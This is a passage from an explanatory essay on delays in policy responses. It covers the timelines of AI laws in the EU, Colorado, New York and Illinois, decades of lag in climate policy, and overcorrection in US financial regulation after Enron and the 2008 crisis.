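- Colorado's AI Act, on decisions about matters such as jobs and housing
- New York's RAISE Act, on the developers of the most powerful "frontier" models
- Illinois's SB 315, which covers similar developers and adds independent audits

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First binding duties | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
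| GDPR | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2016 | May 2018 | second half of 2018 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 | none known |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | never | January 2027, under a replacement law | none |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | none |
| Illinois SB 315 | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | none |

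Two of these dates required a choice. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, and senators later replaced its whole text with the AI law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The table therefore starts from an earlier bill on the same subject, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). For New York, the table uses the governor's first signature as the date of adoption, although she signed the final, amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

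The first duties to take effect are often minor. In Illinois, disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start in 2027, and safety frameworks and audits follow in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The next table therefore lists the wait for the main duties separately, in months.

| Law | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to first duties | Adoption to main duties |
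|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 51 | 25 | 25 |
| EU AI Act | 38 | 8 | 42 or 50 |
| Colorado AI Act | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| RAISE Act | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 5 | 6 | 18 |

Implementation, counted until the main duties apply, is the longest measured part of the delay for every law except the GDPR. New York's law is also an exception if implementation is counted from the March 2026 signature, because the decision then takes 13 months and implementation takes 9. These five laws are too few to show what is typical.

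The recognition lag is missing because nobody records the day a society recognises a problem. The effect lag is missing too. The date of the first fine is a poor measure of it, because many companies change their behaviour earlier to avoid being fined. European authorities issued their first GDPR fines within seven months of the law's start, and France fined Google €50 million in January 2019.

### The AI Act's moving dates

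The AI Act applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the later stages through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission may fine those providers; most transparency duties |
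| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as lifts and medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

Stand-alone high-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under the original timetable, their providers' duties would have begun 26 months after adoption, less than the 38 months lawmakers took to agree on the Act. The Omnibus added 16 months, bringing the delay after adoption to 42 months, longer than the decision itself took. The first of these duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

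The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from a wider package and fast-tracked it to beat that deadline. The EU institutions took about eight months to postpone duties that they had taken 38 months to adopt. A legislature's decision lag evidently varies, and it shrinks when the question is narrow and a deadline is close. Implementation can also be quick, as the new bans apply less than five months after lawmakers signed them.

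The high-risk duties will take time to have their full effect even after they start. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. (Systems for public authorities face a separate deadline.) The duties therefore regulate the inflow of new designs, while the existing stock of exempt systems disappears only as users replace them. Postponement makes this stock larger, because systems that companies introduce during the extra 16 months are also exempt.

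### What the waiting time is for

Implementation lag has its uses. People should know what a law requires before the state punishes them for breaking it, and a company may need months to test its products or change how it keeps records. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the year before audits begin also gives developers time to reconcile the Illinois rules with those of California and New York.

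Some duties also need technical standards. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and standards are supposed to detail how providers can meet them. Until the standards appear, each company has to guess, and may have to redo the work afterwards. The trade group Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint about the Illinois audits, calling them "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

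Authorities also need time to hire staff and set up procedures. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York used its waiting period to open a registration portal, and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. Many EU countries were slower. In October 2026, a lawyer quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) said that member states were still establishing their supervisory authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can in practice begin only once these authorities are established, which adds a delay that no timetable includes.

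How long a law takes to come into effect depends on what it requires. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which they can do without waiting for a standards committee.

A waiting period helps only if people use it to prepare. The EU's two reasons for the Omnibus were that the standards and the national authorities were late, so the first two years had not produced what they were meant to. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the delay only gives Brussels more time, and that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date doesn't change.

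The Commission had wanted the duties to start automatically once standards or other support were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. A flexible date would have spared companies from complying without standards, but it would also have made the lag variable. Because companies help to write those standards, some of them would have gained influence over when their own duties began. Fixed dates avoid this problem as long as lawmakers don't move them again.

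### How lobbying lengthens the wait

The period between a law's adoption and its application gives opponents a second chance to fight it. They can already calculate what the law will cost them, while the people it protects have not yet felt any benefit they would miss.

Colorado is the clearest case. Governor Jared Polis signed its AI Act in May 2024 despite reservations, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Companies criticised it heavily. In August 2025 Polis called a special session to amend it, citing high costs for businesses and governments. Legislators could not agree on changes to its content, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026, as Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) describes. Weeks before that date, they replaced it with a law that takes effect in January 2027.

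The replacement is also weaker. According to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, it drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, and focuses on disclosure. LawFuel reports that enforcement depends on further rules from the attorney general, which a court order has delayed. The delay τ therefore grew while the response strength *k* fell.

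Something similar happened in New York, although the law survived. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor did not sign it until December. New York governors can demand changes before signing a bill, and Kathy Hochul has done so for about one bill in seven, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). The bill as passed would have applied 90 days after signature, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The final law applies after a year. Its fines are capped at $1 million and $3 million, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports.

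In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsor complained that technology companies had spent millions of dollars lobbying. The dates alone cannot show how much of the delay the lobbying caused, because Hochul also wanted to bring the law closer to California's, and the state had to create a new office to run it.

A company that asks for more time may still support the law. Illinois legislators moved the bill's date from 2027 to 2028 in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, among others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill.

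### The pacing problem

Technology keeps changing while lawmakers deliberate and companies prepare. Legal scholars call the resulting gap the *pacing problem*, after work by Gary Marchant in 2011. Margan defines it in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* as an "inordinate and unreasonable lag" behind innovation. Some lag is deliberate, because regulators want to see whether a technology will catch on and what harm it does before they write rules meant to last. Margan thinks this patience suited older technologies that took decades to spread, but is much riskier with ones that spread in months.

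Some companies exploit the gap by entering a market where the law is unclear or hostile, growing as fast as they can, and then asking their customers to lobby for them. Margan calls the result "too big to ban" and gives Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick as the main example. These companies use Collingridge's dilemma to their advantage, since they aim to become hard to control before regulators have made up their minds.

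General-purpose AI models are an example of the gap in legislation. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by purpose, such as grading exams or screening job applicants. A model that can write an essay, a program or a medical letter has no single purpose, and the proposal did not define such models, as Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-3, ten months before the proposal, but few people outside the field took much notice until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

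The proposal was 19 months old when ChatGPT was released, and lawmakers had to fit a new category into a structure that didn't suit it. Whether and how to cover the most powerful models became one of the hardest disputes of the final negotiations in 2023, and companies lobbied to leave them out. Duties for these models began in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 44 months after the release.

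The slow procedure had one advantage here, because lawmakers could add the missing category while the Act was still under negotiation. A faster legislature might have adopted the 2021 text before ChatGPT existed and then had to amend it.

Emborg sees two remedies, speeding up oversight or slowing down the technology, and concentrates on the first. One option is to let the Commission update lists of high-risk uses without a full legislative procedure. This shortens the decision lag but gives up some democratic control, although Parliament and the member states can still object to each change. Another option, a strong central AI office in constant contact with developers, would mainly shorten the recognition lag, but Emborg doubts that either is enough.

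A serious objection to the idea of a pacing problem is that some existing law applies to most new technology. Contract, negligence, consumer protection, discrimination and data protection law apply to an AI system from its first day. The tables above measure the wait for *new* law, so they overstate how long nobody can respond.

In two cases, authorities applied existing law to AI chatbots without having to wait for an AI law. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and restored it about four weeks later after making changes. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions,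 but the tribunal rejected this under ordinary rules on negligence. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) notes that employers who use AI to select staff are also already subject to employment and data protection law.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough. The Commission is not neutral, since it proposed the Act, but its example is good. If an AI system unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may be unable to find out why, which makes it hard to bring a claim under any law.

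Italy's quick response to ChatGPT also depended on earlier, slower legislation. The GDPR had taken more than six years to go from proposal to its first binding duties, and legislators had written it broadly enough to cover a product they had never seen. Existing law works quickly when it already protects the interest at stake, but it helps much less with harms that break no rule. A translator whose clients all switch to AI may have a claim if one of them breaks a contract, but not for the loss of the trade itself.

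## Climate policy as a case of decades-long delay

Burning coal is another harm that no rule prohibited for a long time. When scientists first warned about carbon dioxide, hardly any law limited its release, so governments had to design a response from scratch. Their steps since then are documented well enough to date each one and estimate the damage caused by the delay.

### From the first warnings to Paris

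In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The panel also wrote that the oceans would delay this effect by absorbing heat, so people might get no warning until a considerable change in climate was already inevitable.

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the warming trend was not a natural variation. In 1992 governments signed the UN framework convention on climate change, which aimed to avoid dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries binding emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. It took effect in 2005, without the United States. Under the Paris Agreement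 of 2015, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, but each chooses its own pledge.

The emissions up to 2015 in this table come from Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), and those for 2026 from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. Emissions are in billions of tonnes and concentrations in parts per million (ppm).

| Year | Event | Fossil CO₂ that year | Fossil CO₂ so far | CO₂ in the air | Years available for a phase-out |
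|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 19.5 | 580 | 337 | 140 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony | 21.9 | 760 | 351 | 110 |
| 1992 | Framework convention | 22.5 | 850 | 356 | 100 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol agreed | 24.4 | 970 | 363 | 80 |
| 2005 | Kyoto Protocol in force | 29.6 | 1,180 | 379 | 55 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35.4 | 1,520 | 400 | 30 |
| 2026 | Latest projection | 38.2 | 1,930 | 428 | 7 |

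(The 2026 emissions subtract the carbon dioxide that cement reabsorbs, so they are slightly low compared with the other rows.)

The last column shows how long the world could have taken to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to zero, in a straight line from each year, with an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The calculation adds emissions since that year, including those from deforestation and other land use, to the 150 billion tonnes that the Global Carbon Project estimates the world can still emit. A phase-out that could have taken a century in 1992 would now have to be completed within seven years. These results are rough, because estimates of the remaining budget change and other gases also matter.

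The first of the four political lags, recognition, lasted about 13 years, from the Charney report to the framework convention. The decision on binding targets took another five years, and the period they covered began 11 years after that. The effect lag has not ended, because global emissions have not yet begun a sustained decline.

### The climate responds faster than politics

Physics explains less of this delay than people often assume. Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, once said that people would not see the damage from today's emissions for at least 50 years. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, call this a widespread misconception and admit that one of them had said something similar.

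"Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission" combined 15 models of how carbon dioxide leaves the air with 20 estimates of how strongly the climate responds and 20 of how slowly the oceans warm. Across the 6,000 combinations, warming from a single emission peaked after a median of 10.1 years, with a 90 per cent range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. The oceans delay the warming, while the gradual loss of carbon dioxide from the air reduces it, and the peak comes when the two effects balance. A century later, 82 per cent of the peak warming remained.

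Ricke and Caldeira's result applies to emissions equal to at most about nine years' output at today's rate. Zickfeld and Herrington (2015) found that the lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming grows with the size of the emission.

Warming also roughly stops once net emissions reach zero. Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, compared climate models in which emissions end abruptly. Fifty years later, the median temperature had fallen by 0.19°C, and the models ranged from a fall of 0.44°C to a rise of 0.04°C. The oceans go on catching up with past warming, but the land and sea also go on absorbing carbon dioxide, which offsets it. (Sea level is slower and will keep rising for centuries.)

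People often confuse this case with one in which the *concentration* of carbon dioxide stays constant. In that second case, warming would continue for decades, but only because people would have to keep emitting to hold the concentration steady.

The physical response is still awkward for politics because voters who accept a costly measure will never see its effect on a thermometer. Ricke and Caldeira estimate that a full year of global emissions adds less than 0.03°C, and temperatures vary by several times as much from one year to the next.

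Coal plants also emit particles that reflect sunlight. *Decadal attribution of historic temperature and ocean heat content change* (2019) estimates that such particles offset about a third of the warming people would otherwise have caused, and that they have most of their effect within the decade they are emitted. Closing a dirty plant can therefore add a little warming at first, and a system is harder to control when a correction initially pushes it the wrong way.

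Long-lived equipment causes another part of the delay. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their usual lifetimes. This was more than the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C at the time.

Suppose all such equipment lasts 40 years, its ages are evenly spread, and every replacement from now on is clean. Emissions then fall by a fortieth of their starting level each year and reach zero after 40 years. Over that time, the old equipment emits as much as it would in 20 years at the full rate. Owners could close a coal plant much sooner, so this lag depends mostly on who would bear the loss from closing early.

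### One doubling was enough

Emissions grew by about 2 per cent a year between the framework convention and the Paris Agreement, a rate that would double them in 35 years. Growth was slower before and after, so emissions took 45 years to double from their 1979 level.

Emissions grow very slowly compared with an epidemic. With a growth rate *p* of 0.015 a year, a delay τ of 45 years gives a *p*τ of about 0.7, below the limit of 1 for proportional correction. In Britain's epidemic in March 2020, *p*τ reached 2.2 with a delay of nine days. If governments' only aim had been to stop emissions from growing, they would have had plenty of time.

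But warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. If annual emissions *E* have always grown at a steady rate *p*, that total is *E*/*p*, so each doubling of annual emissions adds as much carbon dioxide as all earlier emissions combined. The actual total more than tripled between 1979 and 2024, because emissions had grown at about 4 per cent a year in the three decades before 1979 and the total by then was still small compared with annual emissions. More than half of all fossil carbon dioxide has been emitted since the framework convention.

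Even flat emissions add to the atmospheric stock every year, which many people miss, as the department store experiments showed. The damage from waiting therefore grows steadily. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), every five years of current emissions adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Tipping thresholds aside, there is no single deadline between success and complete failure, as there was with the weed on the lake, so a late start is still worthwhile.

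A fixed temperature limit, however, sets a deadline for starting even a slow response. If the world replaced its equipment only as it wore out, over 40 years, it had to begin by about 2010 to stay within 1.5°C, five years before the Paris Agreement. For an even chance of staying within 2°C, Open Climate Data gives a remaining budget of 1,055 billion tonnes. That would allow a phase-out of nearly 50 years, so the 40-year replacement that is too late for 1.5°C could still be in time for 2°C.

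### Obstruction and the cost of acting first

Some companies profited from the delay in climate policy and worked to lengthen it. A simple lag model leaves this out because it assumes a delay that nobody chose or benefits from, such as the time hot water takes to travel through a shower pipe.

Exxon's scientists briefed its managers on global warming in the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, and on average they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was.

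The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. In 1995 its own technical advisers had written in a draft that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public and says critics have picked its documents selectively.

If the critics are right, the recognition lag was partly artificial, a distortion of the kind Wiener had feared. The companies had recognised the problem by about 1980, while many voters and legislators still believed that scientists were undecided.

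Obstruction cannot explain the whole delay. Cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefit comes later and goes largely to other countries, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. China accounted for more than half of the growth in global emissions between 2000 and 2013, and it burned coal mainly to grow its economy, a choice that had little to do with advertising in the United States.

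Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer than they have on climate change. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and spray gases could damage it, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. These gases can stay in the air for a century, so the ozone layer would also respond slowly to cuts in emissions. Producers also disputed the science at first. But there were few producers, the gases made up a small part of the economy, and the largest producer, DuPont, supported limits once it expected to sell substitutes.

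The delay therefore seems to have lasted longer for carbon dioxide because acting was expensive and opponents had far more to lose. These causes also reinforced each other, since it is easier to persuade people to doubt a problem when solving it is expensive. Nobody can say how many years the companies' campaigns added to the delay.

A lag model also assumes that a correction, once started, continues. The United States joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again. Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) reports an estimate by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that recent changes in American policy will add about 0.9 billion tonnes to global emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035. The changes could raise projected warming by 0.1 to 0.2°C. A shorter lag would not have prevented these added emissions, because the government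 reversed its response.

UN climate conferences also decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a decision. COP31, the 2026 conference in Antalya, ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall agreement. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and a larger group refused to accept a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out over the wording while many developing countries were ready to accept the draft.

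Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the conference settled 36 other items. But 34 years after the framework convention, its members could not agree to repeat their 2023 Dubai commitment to move away from fossil fuels.

### What the correction has achieved

Under current policies, UNEP expects warming of about 2.8°C by 2100. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, comparable projections were around 3 to 3.5°C. The projection falls to 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and to 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Part of the improvement since Paris comes from revised assumptions about coal use and economic growth rather than from policy.

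Carbon dioxide emissions, including those from land use, grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

Solar power and electric vehicle batteries became far cheaper during the delay. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Battery packs cost over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $115 in 2024. Subsidies in countries such as Germany created early demand, Chinese factories expanded to meet it, and each increase in production lowered the price further.

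This is reinforcing feedback that helps the correction. Fossil fuels became entrenched, as Collingridge would have expected, but the available response also grew stronger because early, expensive measures made later ones cheap. Solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, according to a UNEP passage reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

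The fall in fossil emissions expected in 2026 is weaker evidence. The expected drop is about 0.4 per cent, but the range is from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Carbon Brief attributes most of the drop to the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use. Total carbon dioxide emissions will probably still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes because peat fires and forest damage increased.

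### Living with overshoot

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C and should pass 1.5°C within a few years, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. UNEP now considers a substantial overshoot unavoidable. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) finds that every pathway researchers have assessed overshoots 1.5°C, with the lowest peaking at about 1.7°C.

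In UNEP's most ambitious pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This pathway requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 18 per cent from their 2025 level by 2030 and by 45 per cent by 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Replacing equipment that lasts 40 years only as it wears out would cut emissions by about 25 per cent by 2035, so the pathway requires owners to close plants early.

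Cutting emissions to zero would roughly stop warming, but it would not bring the temperature back to 1.5°C within a useful time. Mail & Guardian reports that this would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently, equal to about eight years of emissions. Newer removal methods, which exclude planting trees, currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions a year, according to the Global Carbon Project. Future governments would have to pay for this removal, mostly to offset emissions that benefited earlier generations.

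### Climate change and AI compared

AI-driven change has similar politics. Companies and their customers gain from AI now, while any loss of human influence would come later and affect almost everyone. The companies know more about their systems than regulators do. Governments that compete over AI have a reason to let others accept limits first. AI may also become as hard to give up as coal once workplaces have reorganised around it.

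One difference is speed. Emissions took 45 years to double. A process that doubled every year would become about 500 million times as large in the 29 years between the Charney report and the start of Kyoto's binding targets.

Human influence is also harder to measure than climate change. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and governments have agreed on a temperature limit. Human influence has no comparable measure, so people would struggle to agree that it had fallen, let alone on how far it could safely fall.

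AI is easier to control than carbon emissions in some ways. Carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines, boilers and fields, while only a few companies can train the most advanced models, which makes AI more like the ozone case. Some of these companies also warn publicly about their own products and have supported laws such as the one in Illinois. People could in principle stop using an AI system tomorrow, and it would leave behind nothing comparable to the carbon dioxide that has built up in the air.

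That last advantage depends on people still having the power to stop. Climate change does great harm, but most voters, workers and consumers have kept their means of influence during the decades of delay. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken those means while people were still deciding what to do.

Falling prices helped climate policy, but they may make it harder to slow the replacement of workers by AI. Solar panels replaced coal more quickly once they became cheaper, because buyers then had their own reason to switch. If AI becomes cheaper than human workers, employers will have the same kind of reason to replace people, and a government that wanted to slow the change would have to counter that incentive.

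## Overcorrection after late alarm

Climate policy has been late and too weak, but a late alarm can also lead to too strong a response. *Overcorrection*, or regulatory whiplash, is a late response that is stronger than the problem warrants by the time it takes effect. Governments often reverse it. The taxi board overcorrected because its count was two years old, so it kept withdrawing licences for two years after the city had reached its target.

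Many political swings have other causes. Suppose the board cuts the number of taxis from 1,100 to 900 and raises it again a few years later. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The board wanted 1,000 taxis all along and cut too far because its count was out of date. This is overcorrection.
- A new mayor wanted 900 taxis, and the next mayor didn't. The set point changed.
- A survey found that the city needed only 900 taxis, and a later survey found that demand had recovered. The board responded in proportion to new information both times.

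A graph of taxi numbers would look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

| | Overcorrection | Changed goals | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the measure takes effect | the problem is already shrinking | the problem may be no different from before | the problem is as large as the new evidence suggests |
| When the reversal comes | after reports of the excess arrive | after a change of government | after a new study or event |
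| If officials had known the facts sooner | they would have done less | they would have done the same | they would have done the same, but earlier |

In the United States, the timing of a policy reversal is a weak test of whether delayed feedback caused it. As the taxi equation showed, a fixed delay produces a cycle about four times as long as the delay, so the direction changes after about twice the delay. With a political lag of two years, policy would reverse about every four years, which is also the length of a presidential term. Voters make the cause harder to identify because their opinion is often "thermostatic", turning against whichever direction policy has just taken.

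### Why policy moves in bursts

The economist Anthony Downs offered an early explanation in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). He described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly gains public attention, holds it briefly and then loses it, though still largely unsolved. People discover the problem with alarm and are eager to solve it, but lose interest when they realise what solving it would cost. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that the US government reorganised its agencies most actively during or just after the peak of public concern.

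If Downs is right, most of the political delay comes before the alarm, and governments then have only a short time to act, which encourages hasty laws. But the public loses interest because the remedy is expensive, which can happen even when the remedy is too weak. A government that relaxes its rules at this stage isn't necessarily correcting an overreaction.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attribute the bursts of policy change to the resistance that precedes them. Vetoes, committees and lobbies keep a policy unchanged for years, until a crisis discredits it and supporters of change rapidly gain influence. They call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, and most of their evidence comes from budgets.

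Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, examined almost 4,000 yearly changes in US federal spending across about 60 categories from 1947 to 2008. Most ranged from a 5 per cent cut to a 15 per cent rise, but very large changes were surprisingly common, and some budgets more than doubled in a year. Total federal spending since 1791 follows the same pattern, with five yearly rises of over 150 per cent and three falls of over 50 per cent. Wars explain many of the jumps in the total, but since 1947 individual categories have jumped without wars on that scale.

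*A general empirical law of public budgets* reports a similar pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) tested whether poor data could explain the large changes and concluded that they were highly robust.

A large change can still be the right size. If the need for a service grows by 4 per cent a year while its budget stays frozen for ten years, the government must then raise the budget by 48 per cent to catch up. It would overcorrect only if the budget rose above the level of need and then came back down.

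Carla Flink and Scott Robinson looked for such reversals in over 1,000 Texas school districts from 1993 to 2010. In *Do governments maintain major policy changes?* (Cambridge University Press), they report that a district that sharply raised its teaching budget per pupil was very likely to cut it the next year, and that districts soon partly reversed most large cuts. This looks more like overcorrection, but spending would also rise for a year and then fall after a one-off grant, without any misjudgement by the district.

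A response can also be excessive without any delay or mistake. *Policy overreaction* (2012), by the political scientist Moshe Maor, distinguishes four modes of overreaction by whether the triggering event was good or bad and whether officials overestimated the information or judged it accurately. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* adds that leaders may overreact deliberately, to please the public or to look well informed. Faster statistics would not prevent deliberate overreaction, because the leader already knows that the response is too strong.

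In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) describes a "regulatory sine curve" in financial law. Investors are numerous and badly organised, so banks usually out-lobby them. A crash makes the public angry enough to overcome the banks' advantage, and politicians pass a reform. When the anger fades, the banks regain their advantage. Regulators then write weak rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and the legislature eventually cuts the law back.

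The name "sine curve" is somewhat misleading, because a sine curve has a fixed period and these cycles vary in length. Britain restricted the founding of companies in June 1720, a few months before the South Sea Bubble burst, although Coffee suggests it did so in response to the crash. By his account, the ban lasted until the railways needed capital. The American reforms of the 1930s stayed largely intact for about half a century, while legislators began to undo those of 2010 within a few years. The reversals also have a different cause from the one in the taxi example. The taxi board changes direction because it finally learns that it has gone too far, whereas banks would oppose even a reform that was exactly right.

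### American financial law after two crises

Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The House of Representatives passed a bill the following April, but the Senate took no action on it. In late June WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted to a larger accounting fraud. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) calls the Act emergency legislation. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with strong confidence in big business had fallen from 28 to 20 per cent in a year, and an election was approaching. Romano examined four of the Act's requirements: independent audit committees, limits on the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited, a ban on company loans to executives, and personal certification of accounts by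 executives. Campaigners had promoted some of these ideas long before Enron failed. Existing research suggested that the requirements would do investors little good, but Congress either missed it or ignored it. The House and Senate bills only required companies to disclose loans to executives until the Senate adopted the ban without debate.

Romano's complaint is that Congress mostly adopted measures unconnected to the problem. This differs from overshooting, which means taking the right measure too far. A short period of alarm makes unconnected measures more likely, since legislators have to use whatever proposals are ready.

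Coffee replies that without a crisis, investors would get no reform, and that legislators and regulators usually fix the flaws quickly. For example, the Act's requirement that auditors check a company's internal controls proved too expensive for smaller companies. The audit regulator soon relaxed its rules, and Congress exempted many newly listed companies in 2012. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, agrees that the Act was unevenly drafted but thinks it appeared to improve how companies were run. He argues that its academic critics were furious partly because it rejected their theories.

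*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers and found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had survived almost intact and that compliance costs had fallen. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review could not show that the Act's benefits exceeded its costs overall. The record fits a reform that was too strict in places and then settled, rather than Coffee's curve, although Coffee uses the Act as an example of it.

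It is hard to tell whether false accounting was already declining when the Act took effect. The number of companies correcting their past accounts kept rising until 2006, but this was partly because the Act made auditors check more carefully. A response can therefore distort the indicator that would show whether it was still needed.

The next reform was slower. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act subjected banks with at least $50 billion in assets to closer supervision, including regular stress tests and stricter capital rules. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which exempted about two dozen banks, although the Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter rules to those above $100 billion.

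Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, concedes that the old threshold of $50 billion was probably too low, so this part of the rollback may have corrected a real excess. But he suspects the new threshold is too high. Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, would have been below it.

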